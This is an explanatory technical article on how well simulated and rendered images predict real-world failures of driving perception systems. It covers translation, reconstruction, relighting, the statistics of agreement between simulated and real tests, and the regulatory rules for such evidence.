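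Comparing groups of similar patches is also less sensitive to tiny changes in an image. The team showed this with two simulated datasets that were identical except for small random changes to the camera's position, of around 1 centimetre, and its angle, of around 1 degree. A degree shifts the picture by about 13 pixels. The detector's results differed more when the team compared them pair by pair than when they compared groups. Because tiny changes can decide whether a detector finds an object, even a perfect simulation would not reproduce every single result.

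The method relies on labels that contain the positions of the cones but not the lighting, so a cone in deep shadow counts as similar to one in bright sun. For pedestrians at night, a tester would also have to match clothing, distance and illuminance, and would find far fewer matches. Comparing groups also can't show whether the detector misses the same objects in real and simulated images. If it misses half of the real cones in a group and half of the simulated ones, the distance between the real and simulated results can be zero even if the two sets of misses are unrelated.

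### A small car on a real and a simulated track

A missed object matters only if it changes what the car does. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) studied this with a model car on indoor tracks, using two driving systems. In one, a neural network trained on 50 real laps turns camera images directly into steering commands. The other uses lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, to detect obstacles and then plans a path around them.

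The team tested each system in up to four ways: a purely real test, a purely simulated test, the real car driving on simulated sensor data, and the real car driving on real sensor data with simulated obstacles added. The three courses were an easy one, a hard one with an obstacle on a bend, and one in an unfamiliar room. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit something or left the track.

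| System and course | Real | Simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car and sensors, simulated obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
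| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

On the hard course, the camera system failed every simulated run and no real one. The simulated car handled differently from the real one, with a left turning circle that was 45 percent too small, but using the real car did not help while the camera images were still simulated. The failures disappeared only when the team used real images, which is good evidence that differences in perception mattered more than differences in how the car moved. These real images still contained simulated obstacles, so the cause was probably the look of the simulated room, floor or lane markings rather than the obstacles.

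The lidar results support the same conclusion, though they have no bearing on rendered images. The lidar system failed half of the real runs on the hard course and none of the simulated ones. When the team gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it passed every real and simulated run. The largest gap between the real and simulated paths over the full run also shrank from 1.37 to 0.25 metres.

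Each figure is based on only a few runs. If real and simulated tests were equally hard, a split of five failures against none would occur by chance about once in 126 tries, but a split of three against none would occur once in ten. Lambertenghi and colleagues also note that their simulator is not fully photorealistic, which may have made the gap larger than it would be with industrial software. They report that the images with inserted obstacles had a structural similarity of 0.93 to the real ones, compared with 0.21 for the fully simulated images. The higher score is unsurprising because most of each mixed image is a real photograph.

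Over all 29 runs with both systems, the car failed seven times in reality and five times in simulation. The success rates were similar, at 76 and 83 percent, but none of the simulated failures occurred on a course that the same system failed in reality. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* describes an earlier study with a similar outcome. Its simulated, mixed and real tests of following another car and stopping for a pedestrian revealed different safety violations.

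### Equal scores, different failures

Average failure rates can mislead because a detector may fail equally often on real and rendered images but in different scenes. Suppose a tester runs a detector on 1,000 paired scenes. It fails on 100 of the real images and 100 of the rendered ones, but it fails on both versions of only 20 scenes.

| | Rendered image fails | Rendered image passes |
|---|---|---|
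| Real image fails | 20 | 80 |
| Real image passes | 80 | 820 |

The success rate is 90 percent in both tests, but only 20 percent of the failures in each test also occur in the other. Fixing all 100 rendered failures, and nothing else, would lower the real failure rate only from 10 to 8 percent.

Counting how often the two verdicts agree does not reveal the problem either. They agree in 840 scenes, or 84 percent, which sounds respectable. But two completely unrelated tests that each fail 10 percent of the time would agree in

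0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 82 percent

of the scenes, mostly because both usually pass. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting what chance alone would produce:

κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11.

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance.

The simulation in this example is still somewhat useful. If the tester stages the 100 scenes that failed in simulation on a proving ground, 20 of them will reveal a real failure, compared with ten on average in 100 scenes chosen at random. A pass in simulation is much less informative. It lowers the probability of a real failure only from 10 to 8.9 percent, which is too little to justify dropping a scene from the real tests.

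The tester should find out how many real failures recur in a second real drive through the same scenes before attributing all 80 missed failures to the renderer. The cone experiment showed that a one-degree difference in camera angle can change the result. If only 60 of the 100 failures recur, no simulation could be expected to reproduce many more than that. The 20 shared failures are then a fifth of the way from the ten expected by chance to the 60 that recur in a second real drive. The tester should also repeat the simulated run, because Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their survey of the reality gap that some simulators produce different outcomes each time.

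Measuring the share of real-image failures that also occur in the rendered images takes many scenes, because only scenes where the detector fails on the real image count. Estimating a share of about 20 percent with a standard error of 5 points requires 64 such failures. A detector that fails on one real image in ten will produce them in about 640 paired scenes. One that fails on one in a thousand needs about 64,000, far more than anyone can build by hand on a proving ground or in a 3D program.

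## Using recorded data to make simulated images more realistic

A recording of a real drive contains the dirt, worn paint and uneven light that artists struggle to model. Testers can use recordings to make simulated images more realistic in three ways. Image translation restyles each rendered frame to look like camera footage. Scene reconstruction rebuilds the recorded street so that a virtual camera can move through it. Inverse rendering estimates the street's shapes, materials and light sources so that a path tracer can relight the scene. With each method, testers lose some of the control or the reliable labels that make rendering useful for tests.

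### Restyling rendered frames

Many image translators are generative adversarial networks, like the one that aged the traffic signs in Synset Signset Germany. In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Lambertenghi and Stocco tested two well-known types, pix2pix and CycleGAN. Their version of pix2pix learned from real photographs paired with masks that give the class of every pixel. Because it works from masks, it discards the lighting the renderer calculated. CycleGAN needs no pairs, only a collection of rendered images and a collection of real ones. It trains one network to make rendered images look real and another to turn them back, and it penalises any difference between the original image and the restored one. This discourages the first network from removing objects such as cars, which should be hard for the second to restore.

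This penalty does not always prevent changes to the content. *CARLA2Real* (Pasios and Nikolaidis, 2025) describes translators that put trees in the sky. If trees fill the top of the picture more often in the real images than in the rendered ones, the judging network can use empty skies to identify rendered images. The translator then learns to add trees, even though that area is still labelled "sky". CARLA2Real, an add-on for the simulator CARLA, reduces such errors by giving the translator the renderer's records of depth, surface direction and material. During training it also compares patches with similar content instead of whole images.

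Lambertenghi and Stocco ran a vehicle detector on 1,064 pairs of frames from KITTI and Virtual KITTI, and a steering network on 197 pairs from a 1:16-scale car and its simulator. They tested each translator at three stages of training, which gave six versions. For steering, three of the six produced images on which the network's errors did not differ significantly from its errors on real images. For vehicle detection, only the most fully trained CycleGAN did. A translator that works for one task may therefore fail for another. Even when the average errors are similar, the detector may fail on different frames.

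Image metrics were poor predictors of which translated frames to trust. Among the pix2pix images, those closer to the real frame by PSNR, a measure of pixel error, tended to have larger detection errors, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35. A better measure compared only the pixels that a segmentation network assigned to vehicles in the real and translated images. Its correlation with the detector's error was 0.49 to 0.57 for pix2pix and 0.15 to 0.33 for CycleGAN, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

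### When translation makes a test too easy

Amini and Nejati (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images for Testing Autonomous Driving*, looked at whether translation changes the outcome of driving tests. They compared CycleGAN and a style-transfer method with their own translator, SAEVAE. It starts with a network V that learns to reproduce images from the real dataset and therefore reproduces other images less accurately. A second network S then learns to alter each simulated image x so as to minimise

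|S(x) − x| + a · |V(S(x)) − S(x)|.

The first term keeps the image close to the original, the second makes it resemble the real dataset, and the constant a sets their relative weight.

Four steering networks had an error of 0.245 on images like those they had trained on and 0.522 on images from another simulator. SAEVAE reduced the error on the other simulator's images to 0.364, closing 57 percent of the gap. When the networks drove on 100 random simulated roads, the cars left their lane 24 to 40 percent less often with SAEVAE, depending on the network, and the simulation took only 8 percent longer.

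These results are weaker evidence about real roads than they seem, because the "real" images in the steering tests also came from a simulator. The object-detection test used real KITTI images, but the detector's mean average precision on them was only 0.014, where 1 is perfect. The improvement from 0.0065 to 0.0079 on translated images is therefore almost no evidence of how a usable detector would perform.

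Fewer failures also don't prove that a test has become more accurate. Nobody drove the 100 roads in reality, so the correct number of failures is unknown. SAEVAE and CycleGAN both make test images more like the system's training data. That removes false alarms caused by an unfamiliar rendering style, but it could also remove unusual features that would cause real failures. Amini and Nejati used a network's internal responses to measure the share of test images that were unlike its training data. CycleGAN lowered this share by 96 percentage points for one steering network and by 69 for another. The measure doesn't show whether CycleGAN removed unusual features of the rendering or of the road.

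A third party inspected the translated images and judged all of them valid, meaning that people could still recognise the road and vehicles. This inspection rules out severe damage, but it might not reveal a distant pedestrian who had merged with a hedge.

### Stronger and faster translators

The newest methods produce much larger changes. In *A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap*, Pasios (2026) first edits each frame with FLUX.2-4B Klein, a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. REGEN, a conventional image translator, then gives the result the look of a chosen real dataset. The table shows the CMMD distance between the Virtual KITTI 2 images and two real datasets, where lower values mean a closer match.

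| Treatment | Distance to KITTI | Distance to Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.73 | 4.81 |
| FLUX.2 | 2.49 | 4.56 |
| REGEN | 2.73 | 3.92 |
| FLUX.2, then REGEN | 1.78 | 3.75 |

To check whether the original labels still fit, Pasios ran a segmentation network on the images. The network's mean IoU with those labels rose from 52.2 percent to 53.4 percent for the KITTI style and 55.9 percent for the Cityscapes style, so the large objects evidently stayed in place. But the network was trained on Cityscapes and may simply do better on images in that style. The check also doesn't cover pedestrians, because Virtual KITTI 2 has no class for them.

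The prompt given to FLUX.2 includes "no geometry changes", yet Pasios lists changes to geometry among the model's strengths. The prompt also specifies film grain, cinematic lighting and a shallow depth of field where appropriate, whereas a car camera keeps almost everything in focus. The edited images can therefore look more like photographs in general while becoming less like those from the camera under test. The method is also too slow for live simulation, and its results vary from frame to frame.

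*HyPER-GAN* (Pasios and Nikolaidis, 2026) is mainly an advance in speed. Its small network processes 79 full-HD frames per second on an RTX 4090 card, compared with 13 for REGEN. Inside Unreal Engine 5, where the card also has to render the scene, the total is 25 to 28 frames per second. The network learns from rendered frames and copies of them translated by an older method. It also learns from matching patches of real photographs, which discourage it from imitating the older method's mistakes, such as invented vegetation and an unnatural gloss on cars.

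The translators in this study gained realism at the expense of the labels. When they restyled Virtual KITTI 2 to look like Cityscapes, REGEN reduced the CMMD from 4.60 to 3.42, but agreement with the labels fell from 46.3 to 41.7 percent. HyPER-GAN reached only 3.72 but kept the agreement at 44.9 percent. (The unaltered images score 4.81 in one study and 4.60 in the other, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.)

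Translation can change the brightness of a night scene even when the lighting was carefully calculated. REGEN and another older translator made a night scene brighter, while HyPER-GAN made it darker, which Pasios and Nikolaidis consider more realistic. Neither change is based on the strength of the lamps, so if a tester has set the headlamps to give a dark coat a luminance of 0.13 candelas per square metre, the translated image no longer represents that value.

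### Rebuilding a recorded street

Reconstruction avoids hand-made models altogether. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that gives the colour and density of every point in a scene for every viewing direction. Gaussian splatting instead stores the scene as a very large number of soft, coloured blobs. Both need a series of photographs and the camera's position for each. The program renders the recorded views, compares them with the photographs and adjusts the scene until they match. In both methods, the colour of a pixel is

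C = Σ cᵢ · αᵢ · Π (1 − αⱼ),

where cᵢ is the colour of the i-th point or blob along the line of sight and αᵢ its opacity. The product covers everything in front of it.

This formula explains why quality falls away from the recorded path. Suppose a wall has a brightness of 60 in the photographs. A solid wall of 60 fits, but so does a wall of 50 behind a faint blob with a brightness of 100 and an opacity of 0.2, because

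0.2 · 100 + 0.8 · 50 = 60.

The two scenes look the same from the recorded position. From two metres to the side, the line of sight to the wall misses the blob and gives a value of 50, while the blob appears as a bright smudge elsewhere in the image. Photographs from many directions would rule out the false solution, but a car records a street only from points along a single line. The problem is worst for nearby objects, because a two-metre shift changes the viewing angle by 11 degrees at a distance of 10 metres and by 2 degrees at 50 metres.

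The lighting in a basic NeRF or splatting model is hard to change because the stored colour combines the material with the light that fell on it. For example, shaded asphalt that reflects 10 percent of 20,000 lux has a luminance of about 640 candelas per square metre, and so does a patch of tar in full sun that reflects 1.7 percent of 120,000 lux. Under headlamps the asphalt should be six times as bright as the tar, but the model stores the same brightness for both. Shadows from the recording also stay on the road. Some newer versions separate material from light, which makes them a form of inverse rendering.

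### How detectors respond to reconstructed images

Lindström and colleagues' 2024 study, which correlated image metrics with detector agreement, also measured how much worse detectors perform on NeRF images than on real ones. They ran three detectors on real frames and on NeRF reconstructions from the same viewpoints. These viewpoints lay between those used to build the scene, which is the easiest case for a NeRF. They then fine-tuned the detectors by training them further on real images with some NeRF images mixed in. The table gives mean average precision in percent.

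| Detector | Real | Reconstructed | Real, after fine-tuning | Reconstructed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 31.2 | 23.5 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 35.1 | 29.3 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 38.5 | 31.7 |

Before fine-tuning, PETR and BEVFormer detected objects almost equally well in real images, but BEVFormer did much better in the reconstructed ones. A tester who compared them only on reconstructed images would greatly overestimate how much they differ on real ones.

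Fine-tuning narrows the gap for all three systems, but the test results then apply to the car only if the manufacturer installs the fine-tuned version. This would not reduce BEVFormer's average precision. Making PETR easier to test in this way would lower its score on real images by 3.5 points, or about a tenth. The manufacturer would also have to repeat any earlier tests of the original version.

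The gap widens when the virtual car leaves its recorded path. The researchers tested this with another version of BEVFormer, fine-tuned on photographs to which an image translator had added typical NeRF faults. Agreement between its detections on the rendered images and on the real ones fell from 77 percent on the original path to 68 percent at one metre to the side and 60 percent at two. A full lane change is about 3.5 metres. Some of the loss may come from the detector, because its training data contain few images taken from such positions. Lindström and colleagues found evidence of this when they turned the cameras by 90 degrees. A network that maps lane lines scored 5.2 percent on these images, but 17.3 percent after training on rotated views. Without real images from the new positions, nobody can fully separate this effect from that of faults in the rendering.

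The researchers left out night and heavy rain because they judged that no existing method for reconstructing driving scenes could handle lens flare and spray. Their method also treats every moving object as rigid, which works for cars but not for a pedestrian's swinging legs.

### Driving through the reconstruction

*Cam2Sim* combines splatting with the conventional simulator CARLA. It takes the road layout from OpenStreetMap, detects the parked cars in the recording and places copies of them in CARLA. CARLA calculates the driven car's movement, and the splatting model supplies the camera image for each new position. The test street in Munich is 450 metres long, with three bends and parked cars but no moving traffic. A steering network completed the route in all three real runs and all three runs with splatting. With CARLA's own images, it failed every time before completing a quarter of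 the route.

That test took place in cloudy weather. Jannussi's thesis behind the tool, *Sim-to-Real Autonomous Driving Testing via Scene Reconstruction and Neural Rendering*, adds tests in sun and snow and with two other image sources. The table shows the average share of the route completed in three runs.

| Source of the images | Sun | Cloud | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real camera | 100% | 100% | 47% |
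| Gaussian splatting | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| NeRF | 71% | 100% | 58% |
| Stable Diffusion | 38% | 71% | 16% |
| Plain CARLA | 30% | 21% | 25% |

Splatting is clearly the best match, and since it did well in two kinds of weather, this is unlikely to be chance. In snow, however, one splatting run went further than any real run and ended only when the model could not render positions outside the recording. Jannussi warns that this could make people overconfident in the system. The NeRF had the opposite error in sunshine, where the car stopped in all three runs at a point the real car passed. These results come from one street and one steering network, so they don't establish how splatting would perform in traffic.

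The test scored only the driving, so it needed no object labels. A detector test would need them, and the reconstructed cars are not exactly where the real ones stood. In *Cam2Sim*, the outlines of the reconstructed cars had an average IoU of 0.58 with the outlines of the cars in the real frames. If the labels come from CARLA and the images from the recording, a perfect detector could fall below the usual IoU threshold of 0.5 on some cars.

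Stable Diffusion is a generative model, so it creates new images rather than rendering them from a reconstructed scene. In the thesis, CARLA supplied masks of the objects, and the model generated a street scene around them. In cloudy conditions, its vehicles matched the real positions better than those in the splatted images, with a precision of 0.38 against 0.28, because the model followed the masks. But its images looked less real, with an FID of 99 against 31, and objects changed between frames. In snow, the network did not get as far with these images as with CARLA's plain images.

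Generative driving-world models extend this approach to whole video sequences that respond to the car's actions. Jannussi names Nvidia's Cosmos as a platform for such tests. A model built for driving should produce steadier video than Stable Diffusion, but steadiness alone does not make it reliable for measurement. A tester who asks for a darker coat needs to know that the model changed only the coat, and how much darker it became. If the model adds a cyclist, the tester also needs a label for the cyclist, because no mask provides one.

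### Relighting a daytime photograph

Inverse rendering recovers the quantities that a path tracer needs. Tzevelekakis, Zhang and colleagues, in *Sun Off, Lights On*, use it to turn a single daytime photograph into a night scene. Their method, SOLO, works in these steps:

1. Neural networks estimate the distance and orientation of every visible surface, and the program joins them into a 3D mesh.
2. Another network estimates how much light each surface reflects.
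3. A third finds objects that could emit light at night, such as street lamps, windows and headlamps.
4. The program removes the sun and switches on some of the lamps at random. Lamps on the same car can share their settings.
5. Cycles renders the scene, and a simple camera model adds exposure, glare and noise.

The lamp colours come from 60 photographs of a grey card under real night lighting, but the researchers chose the ranges for lamp strength from experience. This is a serious limitation for tests, because the relative strength of street lamps and headlamps can determine whether a dark coat is brighter or darker than the road behind it.

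The materials are also incomplete. The network that estimates them was trained on indoor scenes without metals, and its roughness estimates were so poor that Tzevelekakis and colleagues left out glossy reflection. Wet roads therefore do not mirror lamps. Traffic signs do not retroreflect either, and a daytime photograph could hardly show how strongly they should, since the sun is almost never right beside the camera. The mesh contains only what the photograph shows, so a street lamp behind the camera adds no light.

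Even so, SOLO's images resembled real night photographs more closely than images from three competing methods did. On the Kernel Inception Distance, a measure similar to CMMD where lower scores mean a closer match, SOLO scored 0.056, CycleGAN 0.076, a diffusion method 0.117 and a method that swaps coarse colour patterns between images 0.207. The translators often left lamps unlit or kept some of the daylight.

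The researchers also used the images to adapt a segmentation network to night scenes, and tested it on real night photographs. SOLO raised the mean IoU over 19 classes from 60.6 to 63.0 percent, but the whole gain came from trucks, whose score rose from 18.6 to 65.1. The score for people fell from 66.0 to 64.3. The colour-swapping method reached a higher mean of 63.4 although it was the least realistic of the four, so usefulness for training is again a poor guide to realism.

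SOLO's labels come from the daytime photograph, so the night image is labeled with the same object outlines. Some of these objects may be invisible in the dark. A tester would have to exclude those objects or count misses that no camera-based system could avoid.

### The trade-offs against plain rendering

| Method | Realism | Changing one factor | Labels | Light at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physically based rendering | Limited by the models and materials | Any factor in the scene | Exact | Follows optics if lamps and materials are right |
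| Image translation | Closer to a chosen dataset | The translator may change other things too | Need checking after translation | Brightness no longer tied to the lamps |
| Reconstruction | Very high near the recorded path | Camera position within limits, but rarely light | Need aligning with the images | Mostly fixed at recording |
| Inverse rendering | Good, with visible gaps | Lamps, within the limits of the estimates | May include invisible objects | Path-traced from estimated lamps and materials |

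Plain physically based rendering remains the best choice for questions such as whether a darker coat makes a pedestrian harder to find at night, because it is the only one of the four methods that lets the tester set the coat's reflectance and the headlamp's beam to measured values. Reconstruction is better for repeating a recorded daytime drive with a new version of the software, as long as the car stays close to its original path.

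Translation can serve as a second check on a rendered test. The tester renders the street twice, once with the pedestrian in the light coat and once in the dark coat, then translates both images and subtracts one from the other. Any difference far from the pedestrian, beyond rendering noise, comes from the translator. If the rest of the picture is the same in both translated images and the detector still misses only the pedestrian in the dark coat, the rendering style is less likely to have caused the miss.

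## What a simulated perception test can show

How closely a rendered image has to match reality depends on what the tester wants to conclude from it. Lambertenghi and colleagues made this the central point of their October 2026 mapping study, arguing that finding failures, comparing software versions, deciding whether a system passes and estimating risk on the road each need different evidence. The table lists five claims, from easiest to hardest to support.

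| Claim | What has to be true | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The system can fail in this way | A real camera could record a similar image | A rendering fault that causes the failure |
| This factor makes the system worse | The simulated effect has the right direction | A wrong model of the factor, or of something that changes its effect |
| System A is better than system B | The gap costs both systems about the same | An appearance gap that hurts one system more |
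| The system's limit lies at this value | Light, materials and camera are right in absolute units | A constant error in brightness or sharpness |
| The system fails this often on the road | Each kind of scene fails as often as in reality, and the tester knows how common each kind is | The appearance gap or the content gap |

### A possible failure

A single rendered image can support the weakest claim, which is that a detector can fail. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat on a rendered street at night, with the lamps set so that the coat and road both have a luminance of 0.15 candelas per square metre. This proves that the detector fails on that image. To conclude that it can also fail on a real road, the tester has to believe that a real camera could record a similar image. The tester can check this by staging the scene with a similar coat and dimming the lamps until a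 luminance meter gives equal readings for the coat and road. If the detector misses the real person even once, this shows that it can fail on a road, whether or not the rendering was accurate.

If a lane line disappears in a rendered scene with low sun, it could easily be a false alarm, because a wrong guess at the road material's roughness can almost erase the line. The tester should photograph a real road in low sun before reporting a defect.

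The content gap hardly matters for this claim, because a failure counts even if the scene is rare. But passing the test doesn't show that a detector will work on real images, since it may find a rendered pedestrian and still miss a real one.

### The effect of one factor

When a tester changes one factor in a rendered scene, the direction of the effect is easier to trust than its size. In the earlier example, a low sun reduces the contrast of the lane line at every roughness, so the tester can be fairly confident that low sun makes lane lines harder to find, but much less confident about how much harder.

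Even the direction can be wrong if another part of the scene is wrong. The table gives luminances, in candelas per square metre, for the night street from the earlier examples, with a pedestrian whose coat reflects either 20 or 5 percent of the light.

| Light source | Light coat | Dark coat | Road behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlamps only | 0.51 | 0.13 | up to 0.05 |
| Street lamps only | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

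In the headlamps, the dark coat is closer in brightness to the road, so it should be harder to find. Between the street lamps, the light coat nearly matches the road, while the dark one stands out as a silhouette. A tester who makes the street lamps much too strong could therefore conclude that dark clothing helps detection on a road where it hinders it.

A poor model of the factor itself is just as damaging, as the simulated rain in the Eindhoven study showed.

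### Which of two systems is better

A comparison seems to need less realism than an absolute score. Both systems receive the same faulty images, so the errors should cancel. To test this argument, write R for a system's score on real images, S for its score on simulated ones and g for the gap S − R. Then

S_A − S_B = (R_A − R_B) + (g_A − g_B).

When two systems are compared in simulation, the errors in their scores cancel only if the gap between simulated and real scores is the same for both. If the gaps differ, the ranking is still correct as long as their difference favours the better system or is smaller than the real difference in scores.

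Suppose system A has learned to find cars at night mainly by their tail lamps, system B relies on their outlines, and the renderer makes tail lamps too dim. The table shows the percentage of cars each system might find.

| Scenes | System A | System B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, real | 96 | 93 | A by 3 points |
| Day, simulated | 91 | 88 | A by 3 points |
| Night, real | 88 | 84 | A by 4 points |
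| Night, simulated | 74 | 80 | B by 6 points |

By day, both systems score 5 points lower in simulation than on real images, so the simulated test gives the correct difference between them. At night, A scores 14 points lower and B only 4, so B scores higher in simulation even though it is the worse system. A team that had checked only by day that the two losses were equal would not know that the night comparison was wrong.

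The traffic-sign classifiers ranked differently on real and rendered signs. The conditions in which detectors do best can also differ. Fokkinga and colleagues describe a comparison of the rendered dataset SHIFT with BDD100K, a large set of real recordings. Accuracy fell in similar ways on both as conditions got worse, but detectors did best under an overcast sky on the real images and in clear weather on the rendered ones.

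Equal gaps are most plausible for two versions of the same network trained on the same images, but even then a small change can make them unequal. If rendered cars get lower confidence values than real ones, a version that reports only objects above a confidence of 0.5 will miss more of them than one with a threshold of 0.3. Equal gaps are least plausible when only one of the systems has trained on rendered images.

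A tester can measure both systems' gaps on paired images, but comparing the gaps takes more data than comparing the systems on the real images alone. Suppose the tester has 400 paired scenes, each with one car, and the systems disagree on a tenth of the real images and on an unrelated tenth of the rendered ones. The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for the real difference between the systems and about 2.2 for the difference between their gaps. For these 400 scenes, the tester should use the real result. The simulated comparison is useful only for scenes that nobody has recorded, and for those the tester has to assume that the two gaps are equal.

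### Where a limit lies

Engineers often want an absolute number, such as the greatest distance at which the system detects a pedestrian. Errors in the simulation do not cancel in such a number, because it is not a difference between two simulated results.

Assume that a detector finds a coat against a dark background as long as its luminance is at least L. A headlamp of I candelas then lets it find a coat of reflectance ρ up to a distance of

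d = √(I · ρ / (π · L)).

This leaves out that distant pedestrians also look smaller. With I = 20,000 and L = 0.13, a coat that reflects 3 percent of the light is visible up to 38 metres away. If the artist has given the simulated coat a reflectance of 9 percent, the limit is 66 metres. A car travelling at 80 kilometres per hour covers the 28-metre difference in 1.3 seconds. Smaller errors matter less because of the square root, so a headlamp that is 20 percent too strong lengthens the distance by only about 10 percent.

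By day there is plenty of light, so the detection limit depends more on how large the pedestrian appears in the image. If a detector needs a pedestrian to be at least 25 pixels high, the limit for a person 1.7 metres tall is 108 metres with the Synscapes camera. Setting the focal length 2 percent too long increases that distance by about 2 metres. Daytime limits are therefore easier to trust, if the simulated lens blur is right and no denoiser has removed the detail.

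A small error can reverse a test result when the scene is close to the pass mark. Lambertenghi and colleagues give the example of a slight timing error in a scene where the car only just brakes in time. They point out that in other scenes, even a visibly better image may not change the result. They recommend that studies report scenes near the pass mark separately from routine ones.

### The failure rate on the road

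The most demanding claim is a number for real traffic. If P(c) is the share of encounters that happen in condition c, and f(c) is the failure rate in that condition, the overall rate is

F = Σ P(c) · f(c).

Suppose a system misses one pedestrian in 10,000 by day and one in 500 at night, and a tenth of all encounters happen at night. Then

F = 0.9 · 0.0001 + 0.1 · 0.002 = 0.00029,

and night accounts for 69 percent of the misses. If the renderer makes night scenes too easy and halves their misses, the estimate falls to 0.00019, a third too low. This is an effect of the appearance gap. The content gap can do the same damage. With perfect rendering, a tester who assumes that only 5 percent of encounters happen at night gets almost the same wrong number.

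Simulating more scenes does not remove such errors. If a system passes a million randomly chosen scenes without a failure, a standard rule gives 95 percent confidence that its failure rate in simulation is below three in a million. But if the simulation wrongly passes one scene in 10,000, the test misses 100 real failures in that million. A tester would need about 30,000 paired scenes with no wrong passes to show, with the same confidence, that wrong passes are no more common than this. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that tests which share a modelling error are not independent evidence, however many are run.

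An imperfect simulation can still reduce the number of real tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention Sim2Val, a method based on control variates, a standard statistical technique. In its general form, the tester runs n randomly chosen situations both on the road and in simulation, then simulates a very large number N of further situations. The estimate is

F = R_n − b · (S_n − S_N),

where R_n is the failure rate in the real tests, S_n and S_N are the simulated rates, and b is a weight fitted to the pairs. If the n situations happened to be unusually hard in simulation, the formula lowers the real rate accordingly. The real tests anchor the result, so a simulation that is always too easy or too hard does not distort it.

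This saves more real tests when simulated failures match real ones scene by scene. If r is the correlation between real and simulated failures, the tester needs 1 − r² times as many real tests for the same precision. In the earlier example with 1,000 paired scenes, where 20 of 100 real failures also occurred in simulation, r is 0.11 and the saving is about 1 percent. If 90 of the 100 had occurred in both, r would be 0.89 and the saving 79 percent.

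### What researchers and practitioners report

Few studies provide the evidence needed for the harder claims. Lambertenghi and colleagues selected 235 studies from 4,195 publications on testing automated driving. Of these, 179 (76 percent) try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, and some of those also measure it. A smaller gap may still be too large, so an improvement over an older simulator does not show that a test is valid.

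The mapping study sorts the main measurements into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 of the 235 studies use more than one family, nine use at least three, and three use all four. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that using several families does not establish a link between a discrepancy and a test result. For example, a paper can report that its images have a better FID and that its simulated car crashes less often without testing whether the first caused the second. They could not determine how many studies establish such a link.

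To find such a link, researchers can introduce one error on purpose and track its effects. In a rendered night test, they could make the coat three times too bright, then record whether the detector finds the pedestrian earlier and whether the car stops in time. This shows which errors matter in simulation. Lambertenghi and colleagues also want new benchmarks of paired real and simulated tests that report all four combinations of pass and fail. Their search covered only peer-reviewed papers in English since 2018, so carmakers may have better unpublished evidence.

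For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. The practitioners judged a simulator by its purpose, since one that is good enough for testing path planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. They considered perception particularly difficult because shadows, lighting and sensor behaviour are expensive or hard to reproduce, and errors carry over into planning and control.

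One interviewee raised a problem that affects all five claims. A network can behave differently after engineers convert and shrink it to run on the car's own computer, so testing the original network on a workstation may not show how it will behave in the car, even if the images are perfect. The practitioners knew of no generally effective way to decide when a system is safe enough. The study can't show how widespread these views are, because it included only nine interviews, seven of them arranged through the researchers' own contacts.

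### Why validity has a range

A comparison with reality supports a simulation only under the conditions tested in that comparison. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* shows how narrow those conditions can be. It examines artificial rain sprayed from nozzles above a test track, which should be easier to get right than rendered rain because the drops are real.

The researchers set the nozzles to "drizzle" and measured the drops at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres. The average rainfall along six possible car paths through this area ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 millimetres per hour. Many of the drops were smaller and slower than those in natural rain.

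For each path, the researchers worked out which natural rainfall it imitated best. They compared the drops with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain, and the laser echoes from a dummy 20 metres away with echoes recorded in natural rain. One of the two paths they recommend corresponds to 11.54 ± 0.31 millimetres per hour. They widened the uncertainty from ± 0.18 because the drops and echoes did not fully match those in natural rain. The size of the increase depends on weights in their formula, so the probability that the range contains the true value is unknown.

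This result applies to one nozzle setting and one lidar. The natural rain in the reference data never exceeded 20 millimetres per hour, while Jtown, a Japanese test site mentioned in the study, offers rain of 30, 50 and 80 millimetres per hour. The researchers did not use camera measurements for the check because lighting, exposure and background affect them too easily. Anyone who uses the same path to test a camera is assuming it is equally suitable.

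Earlier measurements at another site, CARISSMA, show that an error measured at one setting may not hold outside the tested range. At a setting of 10 millimetres per hour, the system delivered 8.7, or 13 percent too little. At a setting of 50, it delivered 31.2, well below the 43.5 that the same percentage shortfall would give.

A combination of familiar conditions can also be unfamiliar. On the real images from Eindhoven, the large detector did well in rain by day and on dry nights, but much worse on the rainy night. Testers who have validated a renderer on a dry road at night and a wet road by day therefore still need to check it on a wet road at night, where the asphalt reflects the lamps.

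### What the rules require

European Union law already has rules for such evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, sets out how to assess the credibility of a "virtual toolchain", the set of models and programs behind a simulated test. These rules include documentation requirements, so a manufacturer has to justify the simulation as well as present its results.

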